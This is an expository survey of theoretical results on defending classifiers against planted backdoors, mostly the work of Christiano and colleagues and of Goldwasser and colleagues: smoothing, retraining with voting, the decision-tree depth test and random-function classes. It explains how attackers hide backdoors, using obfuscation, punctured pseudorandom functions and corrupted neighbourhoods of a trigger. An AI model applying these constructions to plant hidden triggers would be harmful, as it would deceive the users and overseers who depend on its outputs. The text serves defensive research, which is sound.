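Heavy functions include decision trees of depth log n and functions that depend on only log n of their n input bits, both of which are 2/n-heavy. The standard method for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log n) time, or 10³⁰ steps for n = 1,000, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. Mitigation takes polynomial time, but it requires a supplied model that is wrong on at most about one input in 36 million when n = 1,000, and the defender needs a great many honest examples to check this.

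### Why the two results do not conflict

The positive theorems assume that the correct labels have structure, while the attack on circuits uses an original function with no structure that an efficient defender can exploit. Knowing a pseudorandom function's value at x + r and at r doesn't help the defender find its value at x.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a black-box version of the negative result. If the correct labels are a completely random function, a mitigator can do no better than record the answers it has seen and guess the rest. A learner with only random examples can do as well with a comparable number of them, so access to the suspect model doesn't meaningfully reduce the number of examples needed. They note that Christiano and colleagues show something similar for defenders who can read the circuit.

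They also use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that some assumption about the inputs is necessary. If a learner's guarantee holds for every distribution of inputs, one can draw a moderately large random sample and treat it as the full set of inputs. The sample then already contains the answer to any query the learner makes, so the learner gains almost nothing from queries. The argument fails when the learner needs uniformly distributed inputs, as in all the theorems in the table, because the sample is very far from uniform over the whole domain.

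A backdoored parity shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose the supplier flips a parity's answer at x* and hides the change from static examiners, as with the circuit that always outputs 0. A defender who knows that the true function is a parity can still correct the answer at x* by querying the circuit on a few random inputs, without reading the circuit itself.

This defender can also detect the wrong answer at runtime by comparing the repaired answer with the circuit's answer. "Without detection" therefore means only that the repair doesn't depend on finding the backdoor first. If the model is imperfect, a mismatch shows only that it is probably wrong on that input, since models without backdoors also make mistakes.

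Loan applications and sentences of text are not uniformly distributed over a convex region, and nobody expects their correct labels to be exactly linear. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. Alam and Saalmann include among their open questions whether natural language has any useful form of random self-reduction.

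### Smoothing over the neighbourhood

The repair that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors uses a weaker kind of structure, the idea that nearby inputs should usually get similar answers. Christiano and colleagues note that the repair mirrors randomised smoothing, a method for protecting classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs.

To classify x, the defender adds random Gaussian noise to x many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning answer has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within distance

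R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is about 1.16. With p = 0.6, it is about 0.13.

Suppose a customer activates a backdoor by slightly changing an application. If R for the original application is larger than the change, the smoothed classifier gives both versions the same answer. This requires the model to be locally smooth, meaning that small input changes normally produce only limited output changes. If the answer varies sharply nearby, p falls towards one half and R towards zero. Adding more noise doesn't necessarily help, because it can bring p closer to one half, and with very large σ the classifier gives every input the same answer.

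An attacker who plans for smoothing can corrupt a whole ball around x*. In 100 dimensions, a ball of half the region's radius contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the region's volume, so the corruption hardly affects the model's accuracy. But if the noise is small enough, nearly every noisy copy of x* lies inside the corrupted ball and the vote returns the planted answer. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. Their mitigators query the model at points spread over the whole region, so an attacker would have to corrupt so much of the region that the model would fail the accuracy test.

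Smoothing doesn't help against the attack on circuits either. The closest equivalent for bit strings is to flip a few input bits at random, several times over, and take the majority vote of the resulting outputs. For a pseudorandom function, these outputs are like coin tosses, so the vote changes about half of the clean outputs and about half of the planted ones, as the bound on repairers requires.

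### When there are many acceptable outputs

The link between repair and detection depends on each input having one correct answer. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study defences against attackers who choose difficult inputs for an honestly trained model. In the July 2025 version, Gluch and Goldwasser showed that mitigation and detection are equivalent for classification. As with circuits, comparing a mitigator's answer with the model's turns the mitigator into a detector.

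They also found a generative task in which a defender can mitigate but cannot detect. In generative tasks, a system produces something like a text and many outputs may be acceptable, so comparing the mitigator's output with the model's is no longer reliable. If the two translate a sentence differently, for example, both translations may be good.

The current version of the work also compares defences that publish a fixed model with defences that do extra computation after seeing the input. The distinction resembles the one between global and local mitigation. Gluch and colleagues prove that for some generative tasks, defences that do this extra computation can achieve more than any fixed model. The result assumes several powerful cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data and short proofs that anyone can check.

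These results assume an honest trainer, so they don't show that a defender can repair a generative model with a planted backdoor. The bound on repairers still applies to long outputs if the repairer must restore the original function's exact output, because anyone can check whether the output has changed. The bound alone does not rule out a repairer that is allowed to return any acceptable output, such as one that rewrites every answer.

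## Learnable functions: defence by retraining and voting

The repairs for linear functions and polynomials rely on a formula that relates the answer on one input to the answers on others. A learning algorithm can exploit such relationships without a formula. It takes labelled examples of an unknown function from a known class and predicts the function's answers on new inputs. A defender can therefore train a fresh model on the suspect function's outputs, run it on the given input, and compare its answer with the suspect function's.

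Christiano and colleagues show that, with unlimited time, this defence is the best possible up to a constant factor. With limited time, it still works for every class that an efficient algorithm can learn. For the defence to work, the backdoored function must differ from the original only rarely, and how rarely depends on the VC dimension of the class.

### VC dimension

Suppose a bank approves a loan when the amount lies between a lower and an upper limit, and the class contains one function for every pair of limits. For amounts of $5,000 and $20,000, the bank can choose limits that approve both, neither, only the smaller or only the larger. The class shatters these two amounts, meaning that it produces all four possible patterns of answers on them. It cannot shatter three amounts, because no pair of limits approves the smallest and the largest but refuses the one in between. Its VC dimension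 is therefore 2. With only a lower limit, the VC dimension would be 1, because no lower limit approves the smaller of two amounts and refuses the larger.

On a shattered set, a learner cannot infer a function's values on some inputs from its values on the others, so a class with a higher VC dimension takes more examples to learn.

To shatter k inputs, a class needs at least 2ᵏ functions, one for each pattern of outputs. If every function has a description of R bits, the class has at most 2ᴿ functions, so its VC dimension is at most R. The VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits is therefore at most polynomial in n. ARC notes that the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to the number of parameters.

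### The best confidence with unlimited time

Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the highest confidence that a defender with unlimited time can guarantee for a class of VC dimension d:

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)).

A defender can always keep the probability of failure to one half by guessing. The symbol Θ means this probability is proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The full proof shows that a defender can keep it below 15dε, and that an attacker can force it up to (d − 1)ε/2 or one half, whichever is smaller.

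The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′, and proceeds as follows.

1. It draws m − 1 random inputs and labels them with f′.
2. It uses these examples to predict the answer at x′, without using f′(x′).
3. It repeats this r times with fresh random inputs.
4. It rejects if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′), and otherwise accepts.

ARC calls this defence "distillation plus ensembling". Distillation means training a new model on an old model's outputs, and an ensemble is a group of models that vote.

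### Predicting one answer

The predictions come from an algorithm in Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (1994). It lists every pattern of answers that the class can produce on the m − 1 example inputs and x′. At most two patterns fit the labels of the examples, and if there are two, they differ only at x′. The algorithm chooses between them using a rule that it fixes before seeing any labels.

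For example, suppose the bank's rule has only a lower limit and m = 4. With the four amounts in increasing order, the possible patterns are 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. Suppose also that when two patterns fit the known labels, the algorithm chooses the one with more approvals. If the true pattern is 0011, it makes a mistake only when x′ is the second amount, because 0111 then also fits the other three labels. All four amounts come from the same distribution, so x′ is equally likely to be any of them, and the error probability is 1/4.

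Haussler and colleagues proved that every class of VC dimension d has a rule that makes a mistake at no more than d of the m positions, whatever the true pattern, so its error probability is at most d/m. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) shows that no learner can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than a factor that tends to 1.

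Finding the rule can take exponential time. The algorithm treats the patterns as points in a graph, links any two that differ in only one answer, and searches for a suitable direction for every link. With d = 10 and m = 2,001, there can be nearly 3 × 10²⁶ patterns.

### How a vote can go wrong

If f′ is the original function f, a prediction fails only through an ordinary learning error. If f′ is the backdoored function f*, a prediction can also fail because the sample contains an input on which f* and f disagree, which gives the learner a wrong label. The two functions disagree on each of the m − 1 inputs with probability at most ε, so the chance of any wrong label is at most (m − 1)ε.

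The sample must be large enough to keep learning errors rare but small enough that it is unlikely to include wrong labels. With enough samples, the learner would reproduce f*, including its backdoor.

Voting nearly eliminates the risk from wrong labels. Each vote uses a fresh sample, so if each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing a wrong label, then over many votes it is very unlikely that a quarter or more of the samples contain one.

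Learning errors are harder to correct by voting because every vote is about the same input. For instance, if a loan amount is just above the bank's lower limit, most samples will leave it unclear whether the bank approves that amount, and nearly all the votes may be wrong. The proof limits how often this happens. If predictions from correct labels are wrong 0.5% of the time on average, then a quarter or more of the votes contain such an error at most 2% of the time.

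This argument works only if the trigger is random, because the average error rate of d/m applies to an input drawn from the same distribution as the examples. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input on which learners usually fail.

### An example with numbers

Let d = 10 and ε = 0.0001. Christiano and colleagues choose m just above 1/(5ε), so m = 2,001 and each vote uses 2,000 examples. The chance that a sample contains a wrong label is at most 2,000 × 0.0001 = 20%, and the chance of a learning error is at most 10/2,001, or about 0.5%.

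On the original function, the probability that at least half of the votes are wrong is at most 1%. On the backdoored function, a wrong majority requires that at least a quarter of the votes have wrong labels or that at least a quarter have learning errors. The probability is at most 2% for learning errors and at most e^(−r/200) for wrong labels, which is about 0.005% with r = 2,000 votes. The function is equally likely to be original or backdoored, so the defender fails at most about 1.5% of the time, which gives a confidence of about 98.5%. The whole procedure uses four million examples.

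By the same reasoning, a single prediction from about 450 examples would guarantee 95.5%. The advantage of voting grows as ε shrinks, because the failure bound for a single prediction falls only with the square root of ε. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the bound is about 0.045% without voting and 0.00015% with it.

The required ε becomes very small for large models. For a neural network with a VC dimension of a billion, the bound guarantees 99% confidence only when the backdoor changes fewer than about one answer in 1.5 trillion. But ARC describes VC bounds for neural networks as notoriously weak. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than these bounds require, which would also help a defence that trains real networks. ARC also suggests that ordinary training could approximate the optimal learner with less computation.

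### Where the method comes from

The voting method comes from work on poisoned training data. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who may replace a fraction η of the training examples to cause an error on one test input. Their learner splits the training set into groups, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each replaced example affects at most one group, so it can change at most one vote.

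With a million examples and η = 0.0001, the attacker can replace 100 examples. The learner splits the examples into 700 groups of about 1,430, so the attacker can affect at most 100 of the 700 votes. If the learner uses the prediction algorithm of Haussler and colleagues, its error probability is at most 42dη, or 4.2% for d = 10. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that, for all but trivial classes, every learner's worst-case error is at least proportional to dη.

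The size of the majority also provides a guarantee for each prediction. If 600 models vote to approve and 100 to refuse, replacing any 249 training examples would not have changed the result.

Christiano and colleagues could not use this theorem directly, because their attacker rewrites the function instead of altering a fixed training set. Their defender has one advantage, though, because it can label as many new examples as it has time for.

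### The matching attack

The attack on the ten kinds of loan application, which limited the defender to 95.5%, works for any class if d shattered inputs replace the ten kinds. One input is very common, and each of the other d − 1 has probability ε and a random answer. Because the class shatters these inputs, it always contains a function with only the trigger's answer flipped.

With probability (d − 1)ε, the trigger is a rare input and the defender can only guess, so the defence fails with probability (d − 1)ε/2. The failure probability must therefore grow with dε.

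With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, this attack makes the defender fail only 0.045% of the time. The defender's best achievable confidence for any class with VC dimension 10 is therefore between 98.5% and 99.955%. Hanneke and colleagues found a similar gap between their bounds for poisoned data and left closing it as an open problem.

### Efficient learners give efficient defenders

Only the prediction step uses an exponential search. If an efficient algorithm can PAC learn the class, the defender can use that algorithm instead of the search. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable (Corollary 5.2 of the paper).

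To reach a confidence of 1 − δ, the defender needs slightly more than 200·ln(1/δ) votes and a learner whose predictions are wrong with probability at most δ/6. The probability that the defender fails is then at most δ/2 from learning errors and less than δ/2 from wrong labels. The sample size is polynomial in n and 1/δ, so the defender can choose an inverse polynomial bound on ε that keeps the chance that each sample contains a wrong label below 20%.

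Suppose each application consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, and the bank approves it if certain required facts are all true. A simple algorithm can learn which facts are required. It starts with a list of all 100 facts and crosses off every fact that is false in an approved application. It can err only by refusing an application that the bank would approve, because a fact that is false in that application is still on the list. Each fact can cause this error at no more than one of the m positions, because if the fact is false in two approved applications, either one is enough to get it crossed off before the other is tested. The error probability is therefore at most 100/m.

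For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, so the error probability must be at most 1/600 and m must be 60,000. The defender needs 922 votes, which require about 55 million examples in total, and crossing off the facts takes a few billion simple steps. The defence works if the backdoor changes at most about one answer in 300,000.

### Why obfuscation doesn't protect these backdoors

The defender in this example never reads the classifier's code. Even if the supplier obfuscates the classifier perfectly, its outputs stay the same, so the defence works just as well.

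The backdoored function doesn't need to belong to the learnable class. The proof requires only that the original belongs to it and that the backdoored function rarely disagrees with the original. A supplier could therefore replace the bank's simple rule with an arbitrarily complicated program that gives one wrong answer, and the defender would still catch it. The defender does need to know the original's class, or at least have an algorithm that can learn it.

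An attacker who wants to defeat every efficient defender therefore has to use original functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. The attack on circuits does this with pseudorandom functions. Kaneko's theorem on poisoned data is similarly limited, because one of its assumptions fails for classes rich enough to represent one-way functions.

It is often hard to know whether a realistic class is efficiently learnable. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) connects this question with robustness, the property that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. It uses Gaussian surface area, which measures the size of the boundary between the two answers when inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. One consequence is that robust classes are efficiently learnable, even if no function in the class fits the labels exactly. This could help a defender whose inputs follow such a distribution,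 but in the backdoor game the attacker chooses the distribution.

### Unlimited and limited time on circuits

Theorem 4.1 also applies to polynomial-size circuits. Suppose inputs have 128 bits and circuits have descriptions of a billion bits, so that the VC dimension is at most a billion. The attack that combines obfuscation with a punctured key changes only one answer, so ε = 2⁻¹²⁸. A defender with unlimited time then fails with probability at most

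15 × 10⁹ × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁹,

which is well below 10⁻²⁷. Yet if one-way functions and iO exist, an efficient defender can do almost no better than toss a coin.

The efficient defender has enough information but would struggle to compute the original answer from it. With a hundred billion labelled examples, the algorithm of Haussler and colleagues would predict that answer with an error of at most 1%, and the chance that the trigger was among those examples is below 10⁻²⁷. The number of examples needed is only polynomial, but there may be as many as 2^(10⁹) circuits to consider.

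Far fewer examples would be enough against this particular attack. If the functions for the 2¹²⁸ possible keys differ as random functions would, 256 random examples would almost certainly fit only one key, and a defender with unlimited time could find it by trying every key.

### Sampling a nearby function

Christiano and colleagues describe an alternative in Appendix A that doesn't train new models on examples. The defender knows that f′ is close to the original function overall, even if it may be wrong at x′. It therefore picks a random function h from the class, favouring functions close to f′, and rejects if h and f′ disagree at x′. The probability of picking h is proportional to

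P(h)·exp(−m·|h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the probability that the two functions disagree on a random input, P is a prior distribution over the class, and m now controls how strongly the defender favours functions close to f′. This is called a Boltzmann distribution, after a similar formula in physics.

The paper sets m = 1/ε, so ε = 0.0001 gives m = 10,000. Leaving the prior aside, a function that disagrees with f′ on 0.01% of inputs is then about 37% as likely as f′, and one that disagrees on 0.1% is 0.005% as likely.

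The sampled functions must be close enough to f′ to be mostly right, but spread widely enough that replacing f with f* makes little difference. Because f and f* disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, this replacement multiplies the probability of sampling any function by at most e^(2mε), which is about 7.4 here. So if functions sampled around f are wrong at x* 0.1% of the time, functions sampled around f* are wrong there at most 0.74% of the time. This holds even though the attacker chose f* after seeing x*.

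With a suitable prior, the probability of failure is at most proportional to

dε·log(1/(dε)).

The logarithm makes this bound worse than the one for retraining, by a factor of about seven when d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. Christiano and colleagues show that their method of analysis cannot remove the logarithm. They also give no efficient way to sample from the exact distribution.

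A similar idea helps with poisoned data when no function in the class fits the true labels exactly. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that an attacker can then defeat any learner that uses no randomness. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) overcome this with a learner that picks functions at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as their training error rises. Its error exceeds that of the best function in the class by about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no learner can do substantially better. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, √(dη) is about 3%, while dη is 0.1%. Theorem 4.1 avoids this larger error by assuming that the original function belongs to the class, but a real classifier may not belong to a simple class.

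The Boltzmann method is attractive in practice mainly because it needs only one sampled function instead of many retrained models. Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating it by adding Gaussian noise to a network's parameters, which avoids training from scratch. They consider this more promising than retraining for catching real backdoors, partly because retraining could reproduce the process that made a model deceptive. The defender can also check how accurate the sampled functions are by comparing them with f′ on random inputs, instead of relying entirely on the worst-case bound.

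## Decision trees and random functions: defence without learning

Retraining and sampling both work by predicting what the original function would have answered. For some classes, the defender can skip the prediction and look at how the suspect function computes its output. Christiano and colleagues show this for decision trees, where the defender only has to evaluate the tree once. They also describe classes of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn but that a defender can still protect.

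### The leaf-depth test

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time. Each internal node specifies a bit whose value determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the output. The size of a tree is its number of leaves.

Here is a tree with three leaves for six-bit inputs:

```
x1 = 0 → 0
x1 = 1
    x2 = 0 → 0
    x2 = 1 → 1
```

And here is a backdoored version with the trigger 110100:

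```
x1 = 0 → 0
x1 = 1
    x2 = 0 → 0
    x2 = 1
        x3 = 1 → 1
        x3 = 0
            x4 = 0 → 1
            x4 = 1
                x5 = 1 → 1
                x5 = 0
                    x6 = 1 → 1
                    x6 = 0 → 0    (planted leaf, depth 6)
```

The attacker had to check all six bits to change the answer on only one of the 64 inputs. A leaf planted at depth 2 would have changed the answer on a quarter of the inputs.

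Define the depth of an input as the number of different bits the tree checks on the way to its leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. For trees with at most s leaves, the detector follows the given input to its leaf and rejects if

2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s,

which means a depth of at least log₂(s/δ). Theorem 6.1 of the paper states that this test wins the backdoor game with probability at least 1 − δ whenever inputs are uniform and ε is below δ²/s².

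The test has to count distinct bits, because a tree can check the same bit repeatedly. An attacker could submit an original tree that checks x1 twenty times before checking any other bit, which adds about forty leaves that no input reaches. A detector that counted every check would then reject every input.

### Why the trigger's leaf must be deep

Suppose the original tree checks a different bits on the trigger x* and the backdoored tree checks b. Consider all the inputs that match x* on every one of these bits. There are at most a + b bits to match, so a random input matches them all with probability at least 2^(−(a+b)). Each matching input follows the same path as x* in both trees. It therefore gets the answer f(x*) from one and f*(x*) from the other, and these differ. Since a valid backdoor changes at most a fraction ε of answers, 2^(−(a+b)) is at most ε, or

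a + b ≥ log₂(1/ε).

In the small example, a is 2 and b is 6. Their sum is 8, which is more than log₂(64) = 6 because both trees check x1 and x2.

So when ε is small, the trigger must reach a deep leaf in at least one of the trees. It is unlikely to do so in the original tree. Each leaf at depth k or more receives at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs, and there are at most s such leaves, so a random input reaches one with probability at most s·2⁻ᵏ. The same bound applies to the trigger, because it is drawn at random after the attacker commits to the original tree.

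For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.01, log₂(s/δ) is about 16.6, so the detector rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. In an original tree, leaves that deep receive at most 1,000/2¹⁷ of all inputs, so the false alarm rate is at most 0.76%. The theorem requires ε to be below 10⁻¹⁰, which means the trigger's depths in the original and backdoored trees must add up to at least 34. At least 99.24% of the time, its depth in the original tree is 16 or less, so its depth in the backdoored tree is at least 18 and the detector rejects it.

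Rearranging the backdoored tree doesn't help the attacker, because the inequality holds for every tree, whatever order it checks the bits in. Making the backdoored tree larger doesn't help either, because the proof uses the size limit only for the original tree.

The depth test takes about as long as evaluating the tree once, whereas the retraining defence used about 55 million examples for a simple rule on 100 facts. But the depth test needs a much smaller ε. A tree with 1,000 leaves on 100 bits can be described in fewer than 10,000 bits, so the VC dimension of the class of such trees is below 10,000. A defender with unlimited time could therefore guarantee 99% confidence for ε up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, about 600 times the limit for the depth test. The definition of efficient defence allows the lower limit because s²/δ² is still polynomial.

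A real bank would also have to accept that the detector flags rare rules, whether or not they are malicious. If an honest tree has a special rule for applicants who meet 20 separate conditions, the detector flags all of them. This causes few errors in the game, where such applicants are rare, but the same people would be flagged each time they applied.

### Inputs that are not uniform

The proof fails if the bits are correlated. Suppose an application lists one fact and 100,000 copies of it. Each application has exactly one wrong copy, and each copy is wrong on 0.001% of applications. The original tree checks the fact itself. After seeing the trigger, the attacker submits a tree that checks the copy that is wrong on the trigger. Both trees have two leaves and depth 1, so the detector accepts them both. They disagree on 0.001% of applications, which is below the 0.0025% that the theorem would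 allow for two-leaf trees with δ = 0.01.

Independent bits cause no such problem, even if some are usually 0 and others usually 1. The defender replaces 2^(−depth) with the probability that a random input reaches the leaf, which is the product of the probabilities of the bit values along the path. The rest of the proof is unchanged. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar tests exist for other functions that divide the inputs into regions and give one answer in each, perhaps even when inputs are not uniform.

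### How hard the same trees are to learn

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm is the oldest general method for learning decision trees from random examples. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that it works for every distribution and takes n^(O(log s)) time, where n is the number of input bits and s is the number of leaves. This running time is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically. For each example, the algorithm takes time proportional to (n + 1)^(2r), where r is the depth of the largest complete binary tree contained in the target. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, r can be 9, which with 100 input bits means more than 10³⁶ steps per example.

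Decision trees are easier to learn in some cases when the inputs are uniform. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) describes an earlier polynomial-time algorithm for monotone trees, in which changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. For trees in general, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that uses only random examples.

Functions called juntas are one obstacle to learning decision trees efficiently. A k-junta depends on only k of its n input bits, so a tree with 2ᵏ leaves can compute it. *Open Problem* (2022) points out that a polynomial-time learner for trees would therefore learn juntas on log n bits. The best known method for learning juntas takes about n^(0.6k) steps, or 10¹⁸ when n = 1,000 and k = 10, and *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) calls a substantial improvement a major open problem. *Open Problem* also notes that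 many learning algorithms use their examples only to estimate averages, and any such algorithm needs at least n^(Ω(log s)) estimates to learn trees of size s.

The problem is much easier if the learner can choose its inputs. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (2021) credits Kushilevitz and Mansour with a polynomial-time algorithm for this setting, again under uniform inputs. A defender can answer the algorithm's queries by running the suspect tree. Each query taken alone is random, as in the repair of linear functions, so few answers are wrong when ε is small. Retraining can therefore also defend trees in polynomial time, though far more slowly than the depth test.

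Research since 2024 has not produced a polynomial-time algorithm for learning decision trees from random examples. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (July 2026) still relied on a quasi-polynomial learner, which also checks that the inputs look uniform. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies the greedy method behind many practical programs, which repeatedly splits the tree on the most influential bit. It extends an earlier guarantee for this method from uniform inputs to any input distribution with independent bits. Even when the learner can choose its queries, the paper's bound on the size of the resulting tree is quasi-polynomial if the target tree is balanced.

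Two papers give evidence that learning is hard when the learner must output a decision tree. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size is NP-hard, even with queries. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) links faster tree-learning algorithms to hard problems about error-correcting codes. Neither result rules out defence by retraining, because the defender only needs a prediction on one input and can use any kind of model.

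Decision trees therefore show that defence can be faster than learning. But nobody has proved that trees are hard to learn in general, so they leave open whether defence is possible where efficient learning is impossible.

### Random functions indexed by keys

Christiano and colleagues obtain that stronger separation with random functions. They work in the random oracle model, in which every program can consult an imaginary public source of random bits, the oracle. It returns a random bit for each string and always returns the same bit for the same string. For each n-bit key K, the class contains the function

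f_K(x) = RAND(K followed by x),

where RAND is the oracle's answer. Anyone who has the key can compute the function with one call.

A learner who sees only labelled examples of f_K gets labels that look like coin tosses, and would have to search up to 2ⁿ keys for one that fits them. Theorem 5.3 rules out even learners that take 1.5ⁿ steps. With n = 100, such a learner could try about 4 × 10¹⁷ of the roughly 10³⁰ keys.

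The defender can win by accepting everything. Two random functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so almost certainly no two functions in the class are close enough for a valid backdoor.

The attacker is unlikely to change this by choosing a distribution concentrated on a few inputs. If only ten inputs occur, equally often, many pairs of keys will agree on nine of them, but the tenth has probability 10%, so changing its answer exceeds the limit ε. A valid trigger must have probability at most ε. The defender loses only when the coin selects a validly backdoored function, so to make it lose more than a fraction δ of games, the attacker needs such rare inputs to have a total probability above 2δ. Two random functions would normally disagree on inputs that make up about half of that probability. With n = 100, δ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the probability that a given pair of keys disagrees on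 at most a fraction ε of inputs is below e⁻⁹⁹⁷. There are only about 2¹⁹⁹ pairs, so it is extremely unlikely that any pair would work.

This calculation fixes the distribution before the oracle's bits are drawn, but the attacker in the game could study the oracle first. The defender still wins if ε is below about δ/(5n²). To succeed, the attacker would need 3n inputs and 3n keys such that each key's function differs from the original on its own input and on none of the others. That fixes the values of 9n² random bits. There are only about 2^(6n²) ways to choose the keys and inputs, so it is very unlikely that any choice matches.

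### From an oracle to ordinary programs

The oracle is a theoretical device that no real program has. If a fixed table of random bits replaces it, the same proof works in the ordinary model of computation and gives a class that is defendable but not learnable. But the table needs an entry for every combination of key and input, 2²ⁿ in all, so the functions may take exponential space to compute.

A pseudorandom function would remove the need for the table. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions exist, there is a class of efficiently computable functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable (Conjecture 5.4). Pseudorandom functions can't be learned efficiently because a learner that could predict one could also distinguish it from a random function.

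The hard part is proving that the class is defendable. A pseudorandom function only has to look random for a randomly chosen key, so some pairs of keys can give almost identical functions. For example, suppose each key consists of K and a point p, and the function outputs C_K(x) except at p, where it outputs the opposite bit. Someone who can only query the function will almost never find p, so it is still pseudorandom. But the functions for (K, p) and (K, x*) disagree only at p and x*, so the attacker can plant a valid backdoor at almost any trigger. A proof of the conjecture has to exclude such pairs. Christiano and colleagues thought this might not be too difficult.

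### Backdoors that the description reveals

Accepting everything is an unsatisfying defence, because it works only when there is nothing to detect. Christiano and colleagues therefore modify the class so that backdoors exist. Each function's description now consists of a key K, a point p and a bit y. The function outputs y at p and RAND(K followed by x) on every other input x.

Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed. Given a trigger x*, the attacker keeps the key, moves the special point from p to x* and stores the wrong bit there. The new function differs from the original on at most two inputs, p and x*, so the backdoor is valid for any ε ≥ 2/2ⁿ.

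The defender reads the function's description and rejects if the given input is the special point. For an original function, a random input is the special point with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. A backdoored function must keep the original key, since a different key would change about half of the answers. The two functions can then disagree only at the old special point or the new one. The trigger is almost certainly the new one, because the attacker fixed the old one before the trigger was drawn at random.

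This test would raise many false alarms if the attacker chose a distribution that often produces the original special point. The defender can avoid them by drawing some random inputs from that distribution and accepting if the given input is among them. A valid trigger is too rare to appear often in such a sample.

The class still cannot be learned efficiently, because changing one answer does not make the rest of a random function easier to predict. A defence based on retraining would therefore fail, but a defence that compares the input with p takes only about n steps.

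### Mechanistic defence and obfuscation

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits the structure of how a function computes its output. The leaf-depth test and the check for a special point are both mechanistic, and neither runs the function on any input other than the one given. Few other examples exist, and ARC has asked for more research on mechanistic defences.

Both defences depend on the form in which the attacker must deliver the function. A decision tree that gives one input its own answer must test enough bits to separate that input from the others, and anyone can count these tests. A three-part description must include its special point. Within these classes, the attacker cannot write the function in a way that hides what the defender is looking for.

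If the supplier instead converts a backdoored tree into a circuit and obfuscates it, the defender can no longer read the depth of a leaf. But the defender can still retrain using queries to the circuit if it knows that the original was a small tree and that inputs are uniform.

The functions with a special point have no such second defence, since nobody can learn them efficiently. If iO and one-way functions exist, the supplier can replace the oracle with a puncturable pseudorandom function and obfuscate the whole description. The result is essentially the backdoored circuit from the impossibility proof, and the defender can no longer read the special point from the description.

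## Boolean formulas and shallow circuits: an undecided case

Small decision trees are defendable when inputs are uniform, and polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if iO and one-way functions exist. Boolean formulas lie between the two. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate, so it can be written on one line with brackets, like (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b). A circuit can compute an intermediate result once and use it in ten places, but a formula has to compute it ten times. Listing the paths that lead to a 1 converts any small decision tree into a small formula.

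Christiano and colleagues ask in Question 7.1 whether polynomial-size formulas are efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. No published answer seems to have appeared by October 2026. If formulas are efficiently defendable, they would be the first natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues call finding such a class a central challenge for later research. If formulas are not efficiently defendable, the impossibility result would extend to functions much simpler than general circuits.

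### Formulas and shallow circuits

The paper's question concerns shallow circuits, which have depth at most c·log n for some constant c and gates with at most two inputs each. Complexity theorists call this class NC¹, and it contains the same functions as polynomial-size formulas.

Copying each gate as often as its output is needed turns a shallow circuit into a formula. A circuit of depth d becomes a formula with at most 2ᵈ variable occurrences. If d is 3·log₂ n, this bound is n³, which is polynomial.

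The other direction takes more work because a formula can be long and thin, such as (((x₁x₂)x₃)x₄) and so on, where writing two terms together means AND. Given a formula F, one finds a part G that contains between a third and two thirds of the variable occurrences. Let F₀ and F₁ be F with G replaced by 0 and by 1. Then

F = (G AND F₁) OR ((NOT G) AND F₀).

Each of the three parts has at most two thirds of the original variable occurrences, and the same step can shorten all three in parallel. Each round adds three levels of gates. A formula with a million variable occurrences needs about 35 rounds, so its depth falls to about a hundred.

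Both conversions are efficient, so a defender can do either one before starting the defence. The attacker therefore gains nothing by delivering a shallow circuit instead of a formula, or the reverse.

### Why retraining is unavailable

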